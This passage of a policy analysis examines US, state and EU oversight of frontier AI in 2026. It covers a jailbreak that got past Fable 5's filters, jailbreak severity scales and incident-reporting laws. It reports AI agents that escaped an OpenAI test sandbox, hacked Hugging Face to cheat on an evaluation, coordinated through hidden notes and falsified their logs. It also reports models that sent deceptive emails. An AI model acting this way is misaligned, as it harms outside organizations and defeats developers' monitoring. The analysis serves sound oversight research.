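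Groups that disagree about regulation objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who worried about overregulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" developed in secret. Smaller developers told Nolan they feared customers would prefer models that seemed to have the government's approval. The White House had still not released the framework when Conner (2026) analysed it in *The Many Open Questions* in mid-October. He asked whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. If it does, Britain's AI Security Institute could lose the early access that let it help test Fable 5's defences.

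The review excludes open-weight models, which is odd because it takes place before release. Published weights can't be recalled, so the weeks before publication are the only time a review could make much difference. Some American companies that publish weights don't know whether they could volunteer their models. The government would have little hope of getting Chinese developers to submit theirs, even if the review covered them.

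Officials' use of the framework since August is also hard to trace. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reported in December that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei did not name the models or say whether the reviews took place under the framework. Trump's order gives nobody the power to reject a model. If VandeHei is right, the developers complied for some other reason, and their customers never learned that a review had affected what they could buy.

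### Would it have prevented the June dispute?

Fable 5 would almost certainly have been a covered model, because it would have scored as high as Mythos 5 on a benchmark if tested without safeguards.

That score would not have revealed Amazon's method of bypassing Fable 5's filters. The benchmark measures what a model can do, whereas the dispute was about how well Anthropic's safeguards kept people from using those capabilities. Officials could also use the 30 days to try to break the safeguards, though the order does not call for this. Government testers had already tried this on Fable 5. Another month might have turned up the bypass, but Amazon's researchers found it within days, which suggests that different testers mattered more than extra time.

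The partner stage would have had a better chance of catching the bypass. If Amazon had been a trusted partner, its researchers might have found it while only a few organizations had the model, and Anthropic could have trained the new classifier before the public launch. This would work only if the partners tested the public version with all its filters. But partners who want a model for defensive work usually want fewer filters, as with Mythos 5, and they could use such a version for months without learning anything about the public version's safeguards.

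A review would also have given officials their own knowledge of the model. After a month with it, they could have checked more quickly whether Amazon's method reached the model's most dangerous abilities.

But the order provides no way to settle the disagreement that followed. Suppose that on the thirtieth day NSA testers report a serious bypass, and the developer replies that weaker models can do the same things. The order does not set a standard for judging the dispute or name an official to decide it. It also does not specify what happens when someone finds a new flaw after release, as in June. The developer may go ahead, and the government may try persuasion or use another law. Kessler's July warning about export controls concerned companies that stay out of the review, but a company that takes part and disputes the results has no clear protection from those controls either.

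### What the review leaves out

The order's definition of a covered model depends on hacking ability alone. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but was mediocre at finding software flaws, would not meet the definition. The reported framework refers more broadly to national security risks, which may widen the review, though this is hard to tell because the term has no clear definition. CAISI's agreements also cover national security risks in general.

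A test of ability can also miss how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute ran cybersecurity tests on Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in OpenAI's new series. The two models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, Nolan reported. They created fake identities on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software there. The institute thought the 19 actions came from a few connected behaviours. It had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safety classifiers, so ordinary users would face different conditions. Even so, the American government had dealt with both models in June, and a high score for hacking would not have shown that they might do this.

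The timing of the review leaves another gap because the 30 days count back from a planned release. A developer can use a model internally for months without planning to release it, and the model can still cause harm outside the company. In early May, AI agents in a test of an unreleased OpenAI model began leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository, and went on to share partial exploits and divide up tasks. OpenAI's researchers later traced a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to this behaviour. The order would not have required OpenAI to show anyone the model before the test.

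The reported limits on employees' access during the review would extend oversight to internal use for the first time, but only for models that companies choose to submit. The limits also give companies a reason not to submit their models. A developer whose engineers rely on its newest model to write code would lose some of that help for up to a month, while a competitor that stayed out of the review would not.

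Later measures deal more directly with what happens inside companies, but they too rely mainly on cooperation; binding duties come mostly from state and European law. In late September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump then chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead a new task force, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The task force began work in October by telling developers to report incidents and warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

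### The request to pause cryptography research

The New York Times reported on December 3 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps bank transactions and private messages secret. The order does not mention such a request. Any further work was reportedly to stay with a small team that coordinated closely with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, writes that the agency had made the request weeks earlier, and that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request.

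The discussions began in the summer, according to VandeHei. Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The companies had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. Intelligence officials worried that China might steal the work. VandeHei wrote that it was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

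Anthropic and OpenAI replied indirectly in a joint statement on December 5, confirming that they had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses do not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the weaknesses promptly, consulted the government about what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They were also adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks. The statement did not mention a request or a pause, but it cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

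The same day, Clayton called on the companies to act responsibly, "as they committed in the historic White House Accord" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026, *The world is not ending*). He was citing a voluntary agreement on internal controls as a reason for companies to cooperate on a research matter. On December 8, the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

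Much of this went well. The companies told the government about a danger before anyone exploited it, and on December 2 the NSA publicly urged organizations to replace their encryption faster. VandeHei called this "smart, proactive thinking". A formal procedure might have been slower, and a public one could have pointed attackers towards the weaknesses.

Pausing research is more serious than issuing a warning, because research that could help an attacker also shows defenders which systems to replace first. If the NSA did ask for a pause, no public rule set out how long it should last, what evidence justified it or where a company could object. The agency knew about the research because the companies had volunteered the information. A developer that had kept similar results private would probably not have been asked to pause.

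## What do the laws written for frontier AI already provide?

California has required large AI developers to publish safety information and report certain incidents since January 2026, and New York and Illinois will begin to do so in 2027. The European Union's AI Act also lets officials take a model off the market, which none of the state laws do. These laws apply whether or not a model crosses a border, so the argument over exports does not affect them. But they have large gaps. When OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked another company in July, California officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the incident.

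### California's law and its two successors

California's SB 53 became the pattern for the other states. The law's text, as given in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

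A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures unreleased weights and manages the risks of using its models internally. A risk is catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as an autonomous cyberattack. The developer largely decides what to commit to in its framework, but must then keep those commitments. With each new model, it must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments. It must also regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use.

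Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to that office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event count:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
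- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to produce such deception.

Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which apply only to large developers. Employees who work on these risks can report serious dangers to state or federal authorities, and the law bars the developer from retaliating.

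It is hard to tell how well the law is working. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this, and the attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

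New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would narrow it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amendments, signed in March, aligned the act with California's law. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's thresholds and covers the same four kinds of incident. However, developers have only 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can also add reporting and publication requirements by rule, without new legislation.

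Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the New York office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement mainly gives the company's owners, addresses and contacts. The Act gives the office no power to refuse a statement on the ground that a model is dangerous, so the requirement does not work as a licence. A developer that fails to file risks a fine of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a company of that size.

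The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) adds outside audits. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, checks whether the developer has followed its framework and met its other publication duties, and assesses its internal controls. The developer then publishes a redacted copy of the report. A company could follow a weak framework perfectly, so a clean audit would not necessarily mean that its models were safe.

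The laws in all three states use the same computing threshold, 10²⁶ training operations, which may exclude some of the models they were written for. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer operations than that to train. So it is unclear whether Fable 5 legally counts as a frontier model. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 2027, but it has no power to make them.

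### The European Union's rules

The AI Act applies to providers of general-purpose models, the broad class that includes Claude and GPT. All providers must publish a summary of their training data, and most must also keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test the models, reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computing power but has comparable capabilities.

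Providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both signed, allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach.

These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Since then it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, request access to them and impose fines, as The Next Web reported. Under Article 93 it can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine a provider that does not comply.

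| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who has duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating partly in New York | Same as California | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; stricter duties for systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
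| What they publish | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Same | Same, with machine-readable risk summaries | Summary of training data |
| Incident reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Same as New York | Without undue delay, for models with systemic risk |
| Outside audits | None | None | Every year from 2028 | No annual audit; the Commission can evaluate models |
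| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Power to restrict a model | None | None on safety grounds | None on safety grounds | The Commission can seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |

### Why it does not matter where the weights are

In June, Commerce had to treat a conversation with a server as the export of a model. The state laws avoid this problem because their duties fall on the developer. Under SB 53, a company deploys a model when it lets outsiders use, modify or copy it, or build it into other software. This covers both letting subscribers send prompts and letting people download the weights. Anthropic has the same duties whether a subscriber is in Sacramento or Toronto, and it does not have to find out anyone's nationality.

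The EU's AI Act applies when a provider places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Offering the model through an API, a download or a physical copy all count. A model that runs only in Virginia therefore comes under the Act once its developer offers it to customers in France.

This approach still has territorial limits. A Chinese developer that publishes a model's weights might fall within California's definition, but the attorney general would have trouble collecting a penalty from a company with no staff or money in the United States. These laws also do not replace export controls. They are meant to make developers careful and open about their work, and a developer could comply with all four while a Russian intelligence officer used its model through an account in Singapore.

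### Applying the laws to the June bypass

Of the four laws, only California's was both in force and enforceable when Amazon reported that it had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The AI Act's duties applied, but the Commission could not yet enforce them. Suppose that all four laws had been fully in force on June 12, and that Fable 5 was large enough to be covered.

Anthropic would have had to publish its risk assessments by June 9, when it released the model. Amazon's report three days later would not have started a reporting deadline under any of the state laws, because the researchers' tests had not killed or injured anyone or caused catastrophic damage, and the model had not deceived Anthropic. The AI Act also defines a serious incident by the harm it causes. Anthropic could therefore have kept the report private, but European law would still have required it to assess and reduce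 the risk.

The state laws would mainly have held Anthropic to its own framework. If Anthropic had promised in it to investigate jailbreaks within a day, or to withdraw a model whose safeguards fell below some standard, breaking that promise could have cost it up to $1 million. But a company that promises less has fewer obligations under these laws, and a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models crossed certain danger lines.

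Anthropic's public statements would also have mattered, because SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. The company's first account did not mention that Fable 5 had written exploit code. The omission was probably not a violation, since the code only demonstrated a known flaw, but the attorney general could have asked Anthropic to explain it. Anthropic's argument that weaker models could do the same things would have been less useful under the state laws, which exclude risks from publicly available information only if it is available from a source "other than a foundation model."

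In Illinois, an auditor could later have checked whether Anthropic handled the bypass as its framework required. Only the European Commission could have tried to restrict Fable 5, and only on the EU market. It would first have needed evidence of a serious risk and would normally have had to hear Anthropic's side, so it probably would not have acted the same evening. Under the four laws, Anthropic would have decided how quickly to repair the filters and, at least at first, whether to keep the model online while it did so.

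### What happened at Hugging Face

The July incident involved models that were still inside their developer's own systems. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests how well a model can carry out complex cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks so it could measure the models' full ability. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026) identifies the models as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available by the time OpenAI disclosed the incident, and a more capable, unreleased model.

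The test environment could reach the internet only through an internal service that fetched software packages. According to OpenAI, as KQED reports, the models found an unknown flaw in that service and moved from machine to machine until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face might have the test answers and broke into its systems, partly with stolen credentials. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) described the motive as cheating on an evaluation.

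Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and disclosed it on July 16, before OpenAI had linked the intrusion to its own test. The intruding agents had taken more than 17,000 automated actions within hours. The research groups METR and Redwood Research later found in an independent investigation that the agents had falsified some of their activity logs. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found the message board where they left one another notes, and 700 joined the attack.

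### Why California did not require a report

At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. He was plainly right about most of the definition. The models had escaped OpenAI's control, but nobody died or was injured. The intrusion was an autonomous cyberattack, but there is no sign that it caused close to $1 billion in damage.

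It is less clear whether the deception category applies. The category excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so KQED overstated the exclusion when it wrote that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Agents that falsify their logs seem to be deceiving their developer to avoid its monitoring, so the remaining question is whether the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. Snow testified before late August, when METR and Redwood published their findings, and he may not have known about the logs. OpenAI may have known more, and SB 53 leaves it to the developer to recognize and report an incident.

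OpenAI still had duties under SB 53 if its models were above the computing threshold. A large developer's framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. If OpenAI failed to follow its framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty, even though the company did not have to report the incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation.

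New York's shorter deadline would have made no difference if the event was not a critical safety incident, although the state's new office could write a rule requiring reports of such escapes. Illinois's audits might have helped more. OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine only 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. An Illinois auditor would have to assess the company's internal controls and could demand all materials reasonably necessary for the audit.

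State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. It would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Wiener has an interest in defending his own bill, and a shutdown switch helps only if someone notices the problem in time. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047 and now also wants a stronger law. In August it asked California to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development, according to Fortune (2026).

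### Europe's exemption for research

The European dispute is over Article 2(8) of the AI Act, which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers have argued this puts the July incident outside the Commission's authority. OpenAI was testing its models, and one of them had never been on the market.

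The argument is strong for the unreleased model but weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released to the public on July 9. The exemption covers testing only before a model reaches the market, so some of the activity may fall outside it, depending on which model did what and when. The Act also does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. That limit does not fit the incident very well, because OpenAI meant to keep the test in a closed environment, although the agents attacked a real company.

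The Commission could instead focus on OpenAI's duty to assess and reduce the risks of the models it sells. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On this view, a provider whose test shows that its model can break out of a secure environment must consider what that means for the version its customers use.

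Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argues that the Act also applies once a company deploys a model internally, for example by giving it to its own engineers as a coding assistant. That reading would close part of the gap, but would probably still exclude a model the company was only testing.

Exempting testing makes sense because regulators want developers to find out what a model can do before they sell it, and developers might run fewer dangerous tests if each one brought new legal duties. But the exemption makes the most sense while the test stays inside the laboratory. If a model breaks into a company's servers, the company suffers the same damage whether the model was on sale or being tested.

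### The Commission's planned investigations

The Commission is examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, because Claude reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Both companies first handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to Constantin's summary of Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the office's first requests to leading developers concerned security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape.

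On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Stanciuc reported that, according to a spokesperson, the Commission had only sent requests so far and was "currently assessing the replies". The Commission also wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organizations in the EU. According to Mission Local, Reuters had linked OpenAI in September to another incident, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website in May. Public accounts do not show whether the Commission's inquiry covers that incident.

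OpenAI's break-in also happened before August 2, so the Commission may have to show that the company was still breaching its duties after that date before it can impose a fine.

Nearly five months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, the Commission had not opened a formal case. It had gained its enforcement powers less than two weeks after the disclosure, and the unit responsible for using them had 36 people. Political pressure could also make it cautious. The Next Web noted that President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google $1 billion in July under a different law.

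### Will the state laws last?

The state laws also face federal opposition. In December 2025, just over a week before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order seeking to take control of AI regulation from the states, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026). The order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Trump cannot repeal a state law by executive order, but Congress can override one (pre-emption), and a court can strike down one that conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

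States continued to legislate despite the order. On July 6, 2026, Illinois became the third state with a comprehensive frontier AI law, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Mission Local noted in September that the country still had no comprehensive federal AI law. If Congress passed one that replaced the state laws without imposing similar duties, developers would no longer have to publish frameworks, report incidents to the states or prepare for the Illinois audits.

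California and New York may let developers report incidents under a federal standard instead of state rules if the federal standard is at least as strict. Illinois will accept a federal substitute only if it also requires independent audits. The voluntary federal review of new models could hardly qualify, since the White House has not published the review's rules.

A federal agency may be able to override part of California's SB 53 through a contract, without Congress acting. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and the federal government. If a Pentagon contract forbade a developer to disclose an incident involving its model, the developer might not have to report the incident to California.

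## What powers and procedures would frontier AI oversight need?

If a company reported another way around a powerful model's safeguards, American officials would still have no law written for that situation. State laws mostly require developers to publish and report information, the federal review is voluntary and happens before release, and export controls probably don't cover people who only receive a model's answers. But the specific failures of 2026 give a fairly good idea of what such a law should contain.

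| What went wrong in 2026 | What a law would need |
|---|---|
| Commerce had to treat answering a prompt as an export | Authority over a model offered as a service, as well as over copies of its weights |
| Commerce had published no standard for stepping in | A published trigger |
| Officials spoke of a cyber weapon, and Anthropic of a minor flaw | A common measure of a jailbreak's severity |
| Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence, and officials may not have tested Amazon's technique first | Access for the regulator to the model and its safeguards, and for the developer to the evidence |
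| Both models went offline for everyone | A range of narrower restrictions |
| Lutnick's order had no end date, and Hegseth designated Anthropic without a prior hearing | Notice, written reasons, deadlines and quick review |
| Commerce left comparable models alone | The same tests for every model of similar ability |
| The official negotiating the Pentagon's contract also wrote the risk memorandum | Separation between the regulator and the government's buyers |
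| OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test | Coverage of models before release |

### Whom an order should reach, and when

Authority over the service is the easiest power to draft, because California's SB 53 already counts letting outsiders use a model as deploying it, and a federal law could borrow that definition. The regulator would have to send its orders to whoever can carry them out. A developer can tighten the filters on its own servers within hours. On a classified network, only the agency and the company hosting the copy of the model can switch it off, so an order to the developer would achieve nothing. For open-weight models, the regulator's only useful power is to delay publication of the weights.

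The trigger should depend on both how much harm the model could do without its safeguards and how well those safeguards hold. A model that can break into banks is much less dangerous if only vetted users can get it to do so, and a jailbreak of a weak model hardly matters. Companies' own safety frameworks are not a substitute for such a trigger. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that they sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits and clear decision authority.

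*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal oversight, would have government agencies and national laboratories define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The levels would be modeled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Developers would know what protection a model needs before they finish training it, just as a laboratory that wants to work with Ebola knows what kind of building it needs before the virus arrives.

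A trigger also needs a regulator with enough staff to apply it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a scheme in which CAISI must evaluate models before release but cannot block them, and developers may release a model if CAISI misses its deadline. If CAISI were understaffed, models could be released without a proper evaluation. Without a deadline, though, an overworked agency could delay a release indefinitely by not acting. One compromise would be a short deadline that the agency can extend once, with written reasons.

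Applying the trigger equally could lead to awkward results. In July, the research group FAR.AI measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be defeated for less than $300. Fable 5 had its new classifier by then, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro may have been less dangerous models. Still, a regulator with one standard for everyone would have had to examine them too.

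An agency that buys models may have good evidence of how they fail, and it should pass that evidence on. But its officials want better contract terms, and they can threaten regulation to get them, as Hegseth did in February. A law could therefore bar anyone who negotiates with a developer from drafting or approving a safety finding about it. The law could also provide that refusing a contract term does not count as evidence of danger.

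Oversight of internal use needs its own timetable, because developers can use a model for months before releasing it. In August, SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that Anthropic had developed two successors to Mythos 5 and was using the more capable one heavily to write software and automate engineering. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, suggested assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026). Quarterly checks could still miss a lot, since OpenAI's agents began leaving each other notes in early May and had broken into Hugging Face by mid-July, less than three months later. Developers would also have to report escapes promptly, even when nobody is injured.

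### Grading a jailbreak

In June people used the word "jailbreak" for anything from a trick that gets a model to point out a known bug to one that unlocks all its hacking abilities. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic said it was drafting a common standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing. In early July Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors add up scores on four criteria:

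- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score is for output that matches the work of experts or greatly speeds it up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth:** how many targets or types of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker who knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
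- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can learn the technique. A public technique gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work gets 0.

Capability gain matters most, because if it is zero the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however easy or well known it is. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw, made public in December 2021, in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

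In other cases, the total sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it, for example if the model has revealed a critical new flaw in common software or if no fix is expected soon, but they cannot lower it.

Amazon's technique would probably score above zero for breadth, because it worked on several vulnerabilities, and fairly high for ease, because it consisted largely of asking Fable 5 to read code and fix the errors. But if weaker models could do everything the technique made possible, as Anthropic says, the capability gain was zero and the incident was CJS-0. If the gain was even slightly above zero, the other scores would count and the level could be much higher. Most of the June dispute therefore depends on the capability gain score, and the main public evidence for that score is Anthropic's own testing.

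This makes it awkward that Anthropic wrote the draft. It gave the most weight to the criterion on which it had defended itself. Its partners have their own interests, since Amazon invests in Anthropic, and Microsoft and Google sell AI services.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also rates a jailbreak as less severe if it unlocks only what is already available. Its other criteria are how many kinds of request the jailbreak works on, how many people could obtain it, and its "depth", meaning whether it works for a single answer, a long conversation or an extended task the model carries out by itself.

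Anthropic's draft scale has no separate score for depth. CNAS notes that, according to Anthropic's documentation, Britain's AI Security Institute jailbroke Fable 5 for single answers within hours and for longer autonomous work within days. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, because a technique can work on long tasks without working on every kind of request. But a scale that scored depth would probably rate the institute's result as more serious.

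Measuring a jailbreak by how much it adds to the help attackers can get from other available models would also let several developers with weak safeguards use one another as an excuse. If a competitor's model is easy to jailbreak, attackers already have access to its abilities, so a jailbreak that gets the same help from a better-protected model scores lower. That score fairly measures the added danger, but a regulator could avoid the problem by treating the shared weakness as a reason to act against all of the developers.

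In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, proposed its own rating system for jailbreaks. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, and resembles CVSS, which security teams use to rank ordinary software flaws. The Forum's involvement reduces the influence of any one company, but all its members have a reason to prefer low scores for their own models. Developers know the most about jailbreaks, so it makes sense for them to write the first draft of the system, but somebody with no model to sell should assign the scores.

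### Measures short of a shutdown

A score is useful only if different scores lead to different responses. The responses CNAS lists range from patching the particular jailbreak, to correcting the safeguards more broadly, to limiting access to users with verified identities, to ending public access. The government can also protect likely targets. If a jailbreak helps people attack hospital networks, for example, officials can help hospitals patch their systems while the developer repairs its filters.

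Developers have already built some of the tools that oversight would need. Fable 5 passes suspicious requests to an older model, so a regulator could order Anthropic to redirect more requests this way for a few days. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers of access for security professionals who pass a review, while the public versions of its models block most cybersecurity work. With these tiers, a regulator could restrict one dangerous function to vetted users and leave access to all other functions unchanged.

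### Amodei's proposal for a power to block

On June 10, two days before Lutnick's letter, Dario Amodei called for a law that would let the government stop the release of a dangerous model. He had previously favoured laws requiring transparency, because he thought rules written before the dangers were clear would impose pointless duties and miss the real risks. The hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models convinced him that stronger rules were now needed.

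In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed regulating frontier models somewhat as the Federal Aviation Administration regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would test every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the tests showed that any of these risks was unacceptable. The law would need protections against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions."

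In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) set out ways to write such a law. An agency could act in four situations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required assessments.
- The outside evaluator was not independent or qualified.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- An assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards on.

The agency could seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer corrects the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

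Lawmakers could choose among several protections against abuse, or combine them. They could make the agency go to court for every remedy and forbid it from relying on its own view of the risk. They could also require it to hold equally capable models to the same standard, and give developers fast court review. If a catastrophe were imminent, they might let the agency act before going to court, but its order would lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it.

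With these protections in place, officials probably could not have restricted Fable 5 on June 12 without using the emergency exception. Amazon, as an investor in Anthropic, could not have served as the independent evaluator, and no public assessment had found a risk of catastrophe. The protections would defend well against a political vendetta, but they could be too slow if a bypass were as bad as officials feared. The exception is therefore important, but Anthropic does not specify how much evidence an agency would need to use it.

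Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. The Washington Examiner's opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* made that accusation, comparing the plan to drug companies designing approval rules so costly that generic drugs never reach the market. The framework partly avoids this problem by applying only to developers that earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

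The criticism is stronger for open-weight models. The framework measures risk with safeguards in place, but anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. A powerful open-weight model could therefore fail where an equally capable closed one passed. The difference in risk is real, but the rule would also remove some of Anthropic's competitors.

### How regulators ground aircraft and stop medical products

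Aviation and medical regulators already have emergency powers of this kind. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* likened Lutnick's June order to a recall, but the order lacked several features of American recall and grounding laws.

| Power | Evidence needed | Who decides | Review | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
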